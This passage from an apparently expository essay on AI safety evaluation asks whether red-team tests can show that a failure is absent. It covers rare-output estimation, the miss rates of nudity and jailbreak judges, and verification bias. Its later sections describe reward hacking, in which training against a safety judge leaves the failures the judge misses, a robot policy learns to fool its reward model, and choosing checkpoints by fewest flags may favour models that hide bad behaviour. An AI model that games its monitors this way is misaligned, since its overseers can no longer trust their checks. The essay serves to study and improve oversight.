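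This argument rules out certainty. Barnett and Thiergart go further and hold that failing to draw out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Whether they are right depends on the search. If the same search has succeeded on a good positive control, its failure on a new model can be considerable evidence. A sceptic would reply that the control may not have hidden the ability in the way the new model does, and that the procedure doesn't test methods nobody has invented yet. Researchers can work on the first objection by building more realistic test models. The second means that a negative result can become outdated even if the model never changes.

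### Extrapolating from near misses

The sample sizes in the table assume that each test gives only a yes or a no. But of two prompts that the model refuses once, one may produce a harmful answer in one attempt out of a hundred and the other in one out of a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a prompt's chance of producing such an answer its elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

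They found that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 about one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will elicit the behavior about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values, using a scale that makes this relationship linear.

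They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value in 72% of cases, and it was too low in 34% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

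In a more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and did not test their method with attackers who adapt or users whose requests change. They expect it to extend to billions of prompts but lacked the resources to check. The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from. A backdoored model may have none, in which case testing the ten most dangerous ordinary prompts would show no sign of the backdoor.

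### Making rare answers common

Another way to study rare answers is to make them more common, then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, and sample answers from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. Using this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many.

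Their results support the sceptics' worries about small tests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely next word, a judge model flagged its answers to 1.6% of the requests. When Llama sampled 10,000 answers per request, the judge flagged at least one answer to 74.0% of them. Rewording a request could also change the result. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated zero chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 14% chance when the request was reworded with nearly the same meaning.

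The team checked the method against runs of 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests for which those runs found nothing. The checks therefore provide little evidence of its accuracy for probabilities far below one in 10,000, though some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

The judge also limits the result, because importance sampling estimates how often the judge flags answers, not how often the model fails. With 10,000 answers per request, even a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for 63% of requests to a safe model. Some of the 74.0% may therefore be false alarms, but probably not most of it, since the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B. Misses are harder to rule out, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned system could do harm that the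 judge does not detect.

Liu and colleagues found larger errors when they tested this method on a request about illegal goods, to which Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer about 0.25% of the time. With 1,024 samples per run, the average estimate was 129% too high. Another method that steers the model toward harmful answers returned an estimate of zero in all five runs. An evaluator who used only that method would have reported that the failure was absent.

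Their own method always samples from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones. It then copies answers in rare groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts their weights so that the estimate is correct on average. For the illegal goods request, the estimate was 26% above the reference rate, which could itself be off by a fifth because it came from only about 25 harmful answers. For a much rarer failure, with a rate of about one in 80,000, the variation between runs was larger than the rate itself.

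Sampling from the original model also helps when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues first estimated how often a small model writes very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The estimates from the two steering methods were then about 60% too low, while those from all versions of the new method stayed within 15%. A sampler that concentrates on one kind of failure collects few examples of the others.

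### Estimates from inside the model

All these methods need at least some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a method that would work even if nobody could find an input that causes the failure. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next word piece was a particular one, so they could recognise failures without error. They tested models with one, two or four layers on random strings from eight simple recipes, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. To learn the true failure rates, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each combination of model and recipe. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs.

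The method records the model's internal activity just before the output. It splits each record into a part that points toward the target word and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

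The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the output. Wu and Hilton still think the method is worth developing, because the probability of some failures is easy to estimate even when inputs that cause them are hard to find. For example, it is impractical to find an input that a good cryptographic hash function turns into a chosen code, but we can calculate the probability of that code by treating the function's output as random.

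Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using true rates that an evaluator would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the methods on the same models and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The method based on internal activity avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves through the space of internal activity toward the target in small steps, was less biased, but its estimates varied more and some were serious underestimates.

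Which method performed best depended on how heavily each kind of error counted. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, the method that overestimates performed best. That weighting seems right for a claim of absence, because an estimate of zero could lead to the release of an unsafe model.

These experiments are very different from testing a commercial chatbot. They cover single word pieces from tiny models, while Wu and Hilton expect the failures that matter to involve long answers or actions in the outside world. Recognising those failures would require a detector. Wu and Hilton suggest that a language model could do this, for instance by deciding whether code has bugs, but its errors would limit the estimate just as the judge's errors do in importance sampling.

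### Who has to prove what

If a test cannot settle whether a failure is absent, somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives the evidence needed from the costs of a wrong decision. Let *O* be the odds before testing that the model is unsafe, and *C* the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release makes sense only if the odds after testing are at most 1/*C*, so a clean result has to supply a factor of

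**τ = 1/(C·O)**

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the starting odds that the model is unsafe are even, τ is 0.01 and the last column of the table applies. The evaluator needs 915 clean tests for a failure rate of 1%, but 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. Someone who puts the starting odds at one to 100 gets τ = 1 and would release the model without any tests. When failures are very rare, people who start with different odds will still disagree after as many tests as they can practically run, so they would do better to argue about how the developer built the model.

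The burden of proof determines what happens after an inconclusive test. If developers have to show that a failure is rare, the model stays unreleased, just as a country stays on the list of infected countries after a poor veterinary survey. If a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it after the same test and has little reason to pay for a better one. The sceptics' case is a good reason to put the burden on developers when a failure would be catastrophic. But developers could never meet that burden by testing alone for failures below the boundary, so the rule would amount to a ban unless other evidence also counted.

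The sceptics suggest what that evidence might be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that evaluators of very rare failures should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Srivastava recommends limits on the system's design, safeguards during training and monitoring after release. Barnett and Thiergart would treat a dangerous evaluation result as a last warning that somebody must act now, but would not conclude from a clean result that it is safe to wait.

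Lawmakers also choose between requiring that a failure be absent and requiring reasonable measures against it. The European Union's ban on nudification systems, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images, began to apply on 2 December 2026. An app sold for this purpose is easy to judge, since an inspector needs only one successful demonstration. A general image generator that someone could misuse in this way is harder. If the law required that it never produce such an image, no number of clean tests would prove compliance.

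Under a standard of reasonable measures, the developer could show an inspector which filters it uses, how hard it tried to get past them and what it found. The standard allows some failures, and a developer could appear to meet it with a detector that rarely flags anything. The inspector would therefore have to ask how many of these images the detector misses.

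## Can a detector's miss rate be known? Evidence from image models

The bound 3/(*n·s*) is only as reliable as the estimate of *s*, the detector's sensitivity on the outputs under test. An evaluator may know how often a nudity detector misses nudity in photographs from the web, but an image generator also produces oil paintings, cartoons and half-formed figures. Any nudity that a model still produces after erasure may also look quite different from what it produced before, and this remaining nudity is what the detector has to catch.

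### How NudeNet and Q16 decide

NudeNet is a neural network trained on labelled photographs to find body parts. It draws a box around each part, names it and scores it. The user decides which parts count as nudity.

Q16, the other common detector, judges the general impression a picture makes rather than looking for particular objects. It builds on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains that Q16 compares a picture's list with two lists learned from real images, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative content. The paper also found that Q16 does not cover sexual content, which is why researchers often pair it with NudeNet and call an image unsafe if either detector flags it.

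NudeNet's threshold can vary even within one paper. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, set it at 0.6, but used 0.45 for MMA, one of their three collections of attack prompts, and then averaged the three results. Two other teams also ran the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MMA, so we can compare what different set-ups report for the same model:

| Source | Detector | Share of MMA prompts counted as nudity |
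|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | NudeNet at 0.45 | 93.2% |
| *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* | NudeNet at 0.8 | 87.1% |
| Xiang and colleagues | NudeNet at 0.45 | 70.9% |
| *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* | Vision-language judge, full nudity only | 63.8% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Stricter combined rule | 34.8% |

NudeNet flagged more at a threshold of 0.8 than it did at 0.45 in the test by Xiang and colleagues, so the threshold cannot be the only difference between the two tests. Each team generated its own pictures, and they may have counted different body parts or used different versions of NudeNet. An error rate measured in one test may not apply to the other, even though both papers name the same detector.

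### From photographs to generated pictures

Qu and colleagues compared eight detectors on about 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images that they had labelled by hand. They scored each detector by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On sexual images, NudeNet's F1 was 0.650 for real pictures and 0.596 for generated ones, while the F1 of Stable Diffusion's own safety filter fell from 0.833 to 0.727. The F1 of a classifier trained on generated images rose from 0.692 to 0.815. The detectors often missed nudity in an artistic style and grids of smaller pictures. These results are from 2024 and describe the generators of that time, but they show that a detector's accuracy on photographs may not carry over to generated images.

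A detector's F1 score does not determine its miss rate. A score of 0.6 can mean that the detector catches 75% of failures and half its flags are wrong, or that it catches 50% and a quarter of its flags are wrong. For hateful images, Qu and colleagues also give the separate error rates. Q16 missed 30.6% of them and flagged 16.6% of harmless images, while GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that accepts images, missed 14.4% and flagged 42.5%. Q16 has the higher F1, but GPT-4V would be the better choice for showing that hateful images are absent, provided that people check its flags, because it misses fewer than half as many hateful images.

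The team also left out images that the annotators could not label safe or unsafe, such as blurred ones. These made up 29% of the generated images and 13% of the real ones. A detector in use has to classify such images too, but the scores don't include its errors on them.

A more recent check has a similar limitation. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers with the labels two people agreed on for 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the agreed labels on 59.0% of the images, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. The filter did poorly partly because it looks for sexual content, while the study also counted violent, hateful and political images.

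Agreement of 89.2% means 43 errors in 400 images. Suppose 60 of the images were unsafe. The classifier caught 17 of them, a sensitivity of 28%, if all 43 errors were misses, but it caught all 60 if the errors were all false alarms. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so it can't serve as *s* in the bound, though it's a reasonable way to choose among classifiers.

The choice of classifier also affected a comparison between models. Using the Moderation API, Leng and colleagues found that five newer generators built on language models produced more unsafe images than two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They reported the same trend when they repeated the analysis with the Unsafe Diffusion classifier. But on their long, explicit prompts, one of the five, Janus, had a higher unsafe rate than both Stable Diffusion models under the Moderation API and a lower rate than both under Unsafe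 Diffusion (31.3%, compared with 38.3% and 33.7%).

### Thirty-six flags or none

Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet often flagged non-nude pictures from their erased model, *VisualErase*. They therefore wrote a stricter definition, under which a picture counts as nude only if female breasts or nipples, genitals, an anus or bare buttocks remain recognisable. Male chests, underwear and heavily blurred bodies do not count.

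LlavaGuard, a model that answers questions about pictures, applies this definition automatically by answering whether the anatomy is visible and whether the picture as a whole is a nude. It has to answer yes to both with a set confidence. Also, either its answer about anatomy has to be especially confident or NudeNet has to give a relevant body part a score of at least 0.70. Each extra condition removes some false alarms but can also cause misses.

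One of the attacks on *VisualErase* produced 118 cases. NudeNet at 0.45 flags 36 of them (30.5%), and the stricter rule flags none. The team shows eight of NudeNet's false alarms, which include male torsos, covered people, armour and puppets.

The rule's own calibration gives some idea of how many nude pictures it misses. People had labelled 83 images, 19 of them nude. The rule found 15 of the 19 and flagged none of the other 64. If it were perfect, 118 cases without a flag would put the 95% upper bound on the true rate at 2.5%. Dividing by the sensitivity gives the other rows:

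| Sensitivity of the rule | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% |
| 78.9% (15 of 19) | 3.2% |
| 58.1% (95% lower confidence limit for 15 of 19) | 4.3% |

The last row holds with at least 90% confidence. For at least 95% confidence, the bound rises to 5.7%, still far below NudeNet's 30.5%. If all 36 of NudeNet's flags were correct, the rule would have to miss about 92% of nude cases to have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 36.

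The calibration result makes such a high miss rate look unlikely, but it may be too favourable. Xiang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 83 images and used only images with a definite label. Their erased model also sometimes draws a censor-like blur where a body part would be. If the blur leaves it barely recognisable, a rule designed to avoid false alarms could easily miss it. With only 118 cases, the best solution is for people to look at all of them, including the 82 that NudeNet did not flag.

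The stricter rule also lowers the original model's measured rate. On ordinary prompts, NudeNet found nudity in 94.1% of cases from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the rule found it in 35.6%. Correcting for missed cases by dividing by the rule's lowest plausible sensitivity, 58.1%, raises that figure to only 61%. NudeNet's false alarms, or its broader definition of nudity, therefore raised the measured rate for both the original model and the erased one.

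### Ruined images that count as safe

A model's images can also go unflagged because they show nothing recognisable, which researchers call semantic collapse. The detector hasn't missed anything, because these images contain no nudity. But they also can't show whether the model can draw nudity, so those trials should not count toward *n* when the claim is about what the model can draw.

Leng and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating ten images from each of 50 crude prompts taken from the message board 4chan. Of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 80.0% were damaged by black patches, meaningless pixels or garbled text. The Moderation API classed 99.4% of the damaged images from all the tested models as safe. When the team replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, Stable Diffusion's rate of damage was almost the same, 75.5%, so the damage came from the model's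 difficulty with the sentences, not from the unsafe words. If only a fifth of the images are readable, only 600 of 3,000 trials count, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

In English, the team's long explicit prompts gave the two Stable Diffusion models unsafe rates of 28.0% and 20.0%. When the team translated the same prompts into Chinese, both rates were zero, because the models could not understand them and drew damaged or unrelated pictures. A developer who ran only the Chinese test would have found no unsafe images from models that still make explicit images in English.

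*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, by Kil, Nam and colleagues, tries to separate collapse from success. In results published in November 2026, the team rescored the same pictures with NudeNet at 0.8, Q16 at 0.7 and a vision-language judge, a model that reads both pictures and text. The judge labels each picture "not relevant", "safe", "partial violation" or "full violation". For nudity, "not relevant" means the picture contains no human figure.

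Images from the erasure method RECE often collapsed, or at least lost their subject. On 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack collection, the judge found no full nudity in RECE's pictures, but it also found no person in 36 of them. The upper bound on the rate of full nudity is 3.7% if all 79 pictures count and 6.7% if only the remaining 43 do, before any correction for the judge's misses.

Q16 and the judge also gave conflicting results for SLD-Max, a method that steers the model away from unsafe content during image generation. On 60 prompts about self-harm, Q16 flagged only 13.3% of SLD-Max's pictures, the lowest rate of any method. The judge rated only 5% of the pictures as safe or partial, and the other 95% as either full violations or unrelated to the subject.

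But collapse does not explain the most important disagreement. The table compares the team's own method, EBSG, with SGF, a rival that they ran on top of another method:

| Prompts | NudeNet flags, SGF | NudeNet flags, EBSG | Full nudity according to the judge, SGF | Full nudity according to the judge, EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | 1.4% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 1.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
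| MMA | 12.5% | 42.5% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| P4DN | 6.0% | 9.3% | 25.8% | 2.6% |

NudeNet ranks SGF first on all four collections, while the judge, which the team also introduced, ranks EBSG first. The judge found that only 4% to 8% of SGF's pictures had no person in them, too few to explain the reversal. The definition of nudity probably matters more. The judge's instructions list "topless but wearing bottoms" as a partial violation, and the team counts partial violations as safe. Xiang and colleagues would count a topless woman as a failure. On P4DN, though, the judge found four times as much nudity in SGF's pictures as NudeNet did, which the judge's narrower definition cannot easily explain. Either NudeNet missed a lot of nudity at the 0.8 threshold, or the judge raised many false alarms.

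The team's human study suggests that false alarms are common. Twenty people labelled 400 pictures covering eight kinds of harm, and 328 pictures received the three votes needed for a majority label. The judge flagged 32 of the 34 full violations, a sensitivity of 94.1% with a 95% lower limit of about 83%. It flagged 85 pictures as full violations in total, but only 32 of them were. An evaluator who wants to show absence can accept false alarms, since people can check 85 flags in an afternoon.

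These rates do not apply equally to every kind of harm. The 34 violations average about four per kind, which is too few to estimate the miss rate for nudity. The false positive rate for all eight kinds together is 53 out of 294, or 18%. At that rate, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 27 of EBSG's 151 pictures on P4DN, but it flagged only 4. Its false positive rate on those pictures must have been much lower, and its sensitivity may have been different too.

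### Language-model judges and verification bias

Language models that grade chatbot answers, known as judges, raise the same question. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One judge, StrongREJECT, scored every answer, and people labeled only the answers it had flagged as harmful. The researchers then used these labels to test four other judges.

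The paper gives the number of labelled answers as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The first is right, since the team labelled 2,370 answers and hired annotators to label another 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Only 21.6% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, so the judge's false positives are a much more serious problem than the printed percentages imply.

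These labels show how often StrongREJECT's flags are wrong, but they cannot show how many harmful answers it missed, because nobody looked at the answers it passed. In medicine this is called verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described it in 1983 for diagnostic tests where patients who test positive are more likely to get a definitive examination. If doctors operate only on patients with a positive scan, every tumour they find will be one the scan detected, so the scan's sensitivity will seem to be 100%.

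The bias also affects the results for the other four judges. For each combination of attack and model, the team selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better. For example, a classifier from the HarmBench test suite was right 45% of the time on Llama's answers to plain requests and 58% on a Gemma model's. But the test included only answers that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. It was unusually hard because StrongREJECT had wrongly marked all the harmless ones, and it could not reveal any kind of harmful answer that all five judges miss.

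Judges are likely to share errors. Schwinn and colleagues report cases in which a judge's accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. A panel of such judges would agree on many wrong verdicts.

Begg and Greenes's correction requires people to also check some of the negatives. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and 216 of the flags are correct. People then label 500 of the 9,000 unflagged answers, chosen at random, and find 5 harmful ones. This suggests the judge missed about 90 harmful answers among the 9,000, so its sensitivity is about 216/306, or 71%. If people find none, the judge probably missed at most 54, which would make its sensitivity at least 80%.

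Schwinn and colleagues skipped this step because nearly all the unflagged answers would be harmless, and some of their attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request. Their reason is sound. If the same 1,000 flags came from a million answers, and 500 randomly chosen unflagged answers were all labeled harmless, the judge could still have missed almost 6,000 failures, and its sensitivity could be as low as 3.5%. Random checks work well when failures are fairly common, but they require very many labels when failures are rare, which is the case that matters most for a claim of absence.

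The paper recommends multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the share of flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the cases the detector missed, so it can only lower the rate. An evaluator who wants to show absence also has to divide by the detector's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, avoided the bias by using 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, all of which three people had labelled. The last column of the table applies the measured sensitivities to 3,000 clean trials:

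| Judge | Sensitivity | Share of flags that are correct | Upper bound after 3,000 trials without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 0.10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 0.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 0.57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 1.7% |

The last three are general language models given a short instruction to act as judges. When they flag an answer they are usually right, so a developer who checks only the flagged answers would think they work well. But the smallest misses 94% of harmful answers. Gao used small open models and did not tune the instruction, so better models or wording could do much better. In *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V's F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending only on the wording.

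The HarmBench classifier was right on 90.1% of Gao's answers, although Schwinn and colleagues had found that it did about as well as guessing. The difference is unsurprising, because HarmBench's developers built the validation set to test this classifier, while Schwinn and colleagues used only answers that had already triggered another judge. An evaluator with a new model and a new attack cannot assume that either figure applies.

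### Planting failures on purpose

An evaluator who cannot find enough natural failures can plant known ones among the outputs under test, run the usual procedure and count how many it reports. If it reports all of 60 planted failures, the rule of three gives a miss rate of at most 5% for failures of that kind, at 95% confidence. This avoids searching through a million harmless outputs and tests every step from the output to the final verdict. It would have exposed the fault in the quality gate that Zhang and colleagues studied, where the judge flagged suspected failures but the flags led to no action.

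Planted failures can also test human annotators. Gao's two annotators had to recognise harmful answers among a set of known cases before their labels counted. One found 12 out of 12 and the other 11 out of 12. The test was a sensible precaution, but the sample was so small that even a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%.

The main problem is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. People tend to plant clear examples, often from collections that an earlier detector helped to assemble. The failures that remain after erasure are those the developer's own tests missed, so they are more likely to be odd or indistinct. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of plain nude photographs but only 40% of the half-blurred figures that a model still draws after erasure. An evaluator who plants only photographs will report an upper bound on the failure rate of about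 0.105% after 3,000 clean trials, instead of the correct 0.25%.

Qu and colleagues tested how an image's appearance affects detection. They took 40 violent or sexual photographs that the detectors had classified correctly and made nine variations of each, six as oil paintings of increasing strength and three as grids of 4, 9 and 16 tiles. After they removed pictures whose content had changed, 17 photographs and 153 variations remained. The detectors generally caught a smaller share of the variations as the style became stronger or the grid finer, which suggests that style and layout were responsible. A drop from the original photographs alone would have been weaker evidence, because the team had chosen photographs that the detectors caught, so almost any change would have lowered the share.

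Evaluators can use the same method to make planted failures harder to detect, varying the style, blur and cropping until the detector begins to miss some. They can then use its sensitivity on the hardest pictures that people still recognise as failures. They can also take failures from a version of the model that the developer has only partly erased, because those should look more like the final model's remaining failures than photographs do. The developer should not see the planted cases in advance, or the detector may learn to find them and little else.

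Evaluators can only plant failures that somebody has thought of. If the detector finds them, the evaluator has learned about failures of that kind and can only hope that natural ones are similar. Misses are more conclusive. If a detector fails to flag 10 of 20 planted images that people easily recognise as nude, an evaluator who gets no flags on the real outputs cannot assume a sensitivity of 95% when calculating a bound on how many of them are nude.

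## What if the system was fitted to its detector?

An evaluator can carefully measure a detector's miss rate and still get the wrong figure, because developers often use the same detector to build the system. Training then removes the failures the detector catches and leaves the ones it misses. This is one form of detector-generator collusion, which is any dependence, accidental or deliberate, that makes a system's failures the kind its detector misses.

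Most forms of collusion between a system and its detector need no intent, though the word suggests it. The detector may supply the system's training data or reward. The developer may build several versions and release the one with the fewest flags. The system and the detector may share a component or have learned from similar data, so that both make the same mistakes. Collusion is intentional only when a capable AI judge recognises a failure and chooses not to flag it.

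### How training lowers a detector's sensitivity

Suppose a model fails on 11% of prompts. On 10% of prompts, the failure is plainly visible, and the detector catches 95% of these failures. On the other 1%, the failure is in the detector's blind spot, and the detector catches 5% of these. The detector raises no false alarms. The developer trains the model against the detector's flags, which removes 99% of the visible failures and none of the blind-spot failures.

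| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failures in the blind spot | 1% | 1% |
| True failure rate | 11% | 1.1% |
| Flagged rate | 9.55% | 0.145% |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 13% |
| Failure rate estimated with the old sensitivity | 11% | 0.17% |

The model really has become ten times safer, but the flagged rate has fallen 66-fold. An evaluator who applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old sensitivity therefore estimates a failure rate of 0.17%, when the true rate is 1.1%. Nobody intended this. The detector still catches 95% of the visible failures and 5% of the rest, but its overall sensitivity is an average of these two figures, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. That sensitivity has fallen because training has made visible failures a smaller share of the total.

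A run with no flags can also mislead. If training removed every visible failure, the flagged rate would be 0.05%, and 3,000 outputs would have a 22% chance of producing no flags. An evaluator using the old sensitivity would then report an upper bound of about 0.115% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 1%.

Uneven misses cause more trouble than frequent ones. A detector that catches half of every kind of failure has a lower sensitivity than 87%, but training against it would reduce all kinds about equally, so its sensitivity would stay near 50%.

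### Safety judges as rewards

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in language models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus a safety judge's estimated probability of harm. Another model, Qwen3Guard, also scored the answers, but its scores were not used in the reward. A "confident miss" was an answer that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful but the safety judge passed with high confidence.

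The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 for three runs on Llama-3.1-8B. Jev is a commercial judge, and WildGuard is an open one.

| Reward | Harmful share of answers | Confident misses, share of all answers | Confident misses, share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Jev, yes or no | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
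| WildGuard, probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 3% → 55% |

The WildGuard run looks much like the worked example. Harmful answers fell by about 95%, but the number of confident misses hardly changed, so their share of harmful answers rose from 3% to more than half. An evaluator who used the miss rate from the start of training would have been badly wrong by the end.

Confident misses can make up a growing share of a model's remaining harm without the model becoming more dangerous. When the reward was Jev's probability, confident misses became rarer in all 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven, but their share of the remaining harm usually rose. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. They use "escape" only for runs in which confident misses become more common, as happened when the reward was 1 or 0 depending on whether Jev's probability of harm was below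 50%. The model trained this way still did better on HarmBench, where the attack success rate fell from 28.7% to 16.3%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved it.

Training can make a failure more common because reinforcement learning favors outcomes that earn more reward than the alternatives. According to *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on a learned visual reward, the optimal policy multiplies each outcome's old probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a robot succeeds 20% of the time, picks the wrong object 10% of the time and fails obviously the other 70%. The reward model gives these outcomes 1, 0.8 and 0, and the multiplier for a reward of *r* is e<sup>2*r*</sup>. After training, the robot succeeds 55% of the time, picks the wrong object 18.5% of the time and fails obviously about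 26% of the time.

In the experiments, successes and wrong-object failures did rise together, while training on the simulator's own record of completed tasks raised only successes. *CriticHack* points out that the two usual checks would have missed the problem, because the reward model could tell successful attempts from failed ones and the robot's success rate went up.

The percentages for language models are less certain than they look, because Qwen3Guard also misses some kinds of unsafe answers. When a second outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the same WildGuard run, confident misses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers. Most of the answers behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard rated only 18 of 310 such answers as unsafe. In a repeat of the run, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

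However, two annotators checked 60 answers from two Jev runs, all passed by Jev but flagged by Qwen3Guard, and judged only 13.3% harmful. They often disagreed, and they never both called the same confident miss harmful. Many of these misses are therefore borderline, and the outside judges probably overestimate how much harm the training judge misses.

### NudeNet on both sides of an erasure test

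A detector can shape a system through its training data as well as through the reward. *VisualErase*, the image model with nudity erased, learned from 109 pairs of pictures, each showing a nude and the same scene with clothes added. Xiang and colleagues used NudeNet's detections to mark where the clothes should go, and an image editor painted them in, leaving everything outside the marked area unchanged. If NudeNet had overlooked a body part, the "clothed" picture would still have shown it, and training would have treated that picture as the desired result. The team kept only pairs in which the nudity was gone. 109 pairs are few enough for people to inspect, but the risk grows with a larger collection built automatically.

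Testing such a model with NudeNet alone would be circular, so the team sensibly added a second evaluator based on LlavaGuard. The results give no sign that the model learned to draw nudity that NudeNet misses. If it had, the second evaluator should have found nudity in pictures that NudeNet passed. Instead, under the TINA+ attack, NudeNet flagged 19.5% of cases and the second evaluator flagged none. However, the two evaluators are not fully independent, because the second evaluator's rule includes NudeNet's score.

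For the erasure of Taylor Swift's face, the team used the same celebrity detector to locate her face in the source pictures, confirm that 300 edited candidates no longer showed her, and score the finished model. The team checked the eight flagged pictures, but this could not reveal pictures in which people would recognise her and the detector would not. Showing people a random sample of the unflagged pictures would be an easy way to look for such pictures.

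### Choosing the version with the fewest flags

A developer who never trains on a detector can still fit a system to it by choosing the version with the fewest flags. A version may have fewer flags because it fails less often or because the detector misses more of its failures, and choosing this way favours both kinds of version.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far such a choice can mislead. Somebody generates *K* candidates and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores' errors have no systematic bias and large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

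**√(2v·ln K)**

where *v* measures the spread of the errors and equals their variance if they are normal. With *v* = 1, the limit is 2.1 for ten candidates and 3.7 for a thousand. Choosing among more candidates makes the overstatement worse, but slowly.

This fits Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which considers developers who choose between saved versions of a model by how often a monitor raises an alarm. The developers might accidentally pick a version that is better at hiding bad behaviour, but the paper describes this effect as probably minor. Choosing among ten versions gives the detector far less influence than training does. For comparison, each training run in the experiments by Lee and colleagues used 76,800 scored answers.

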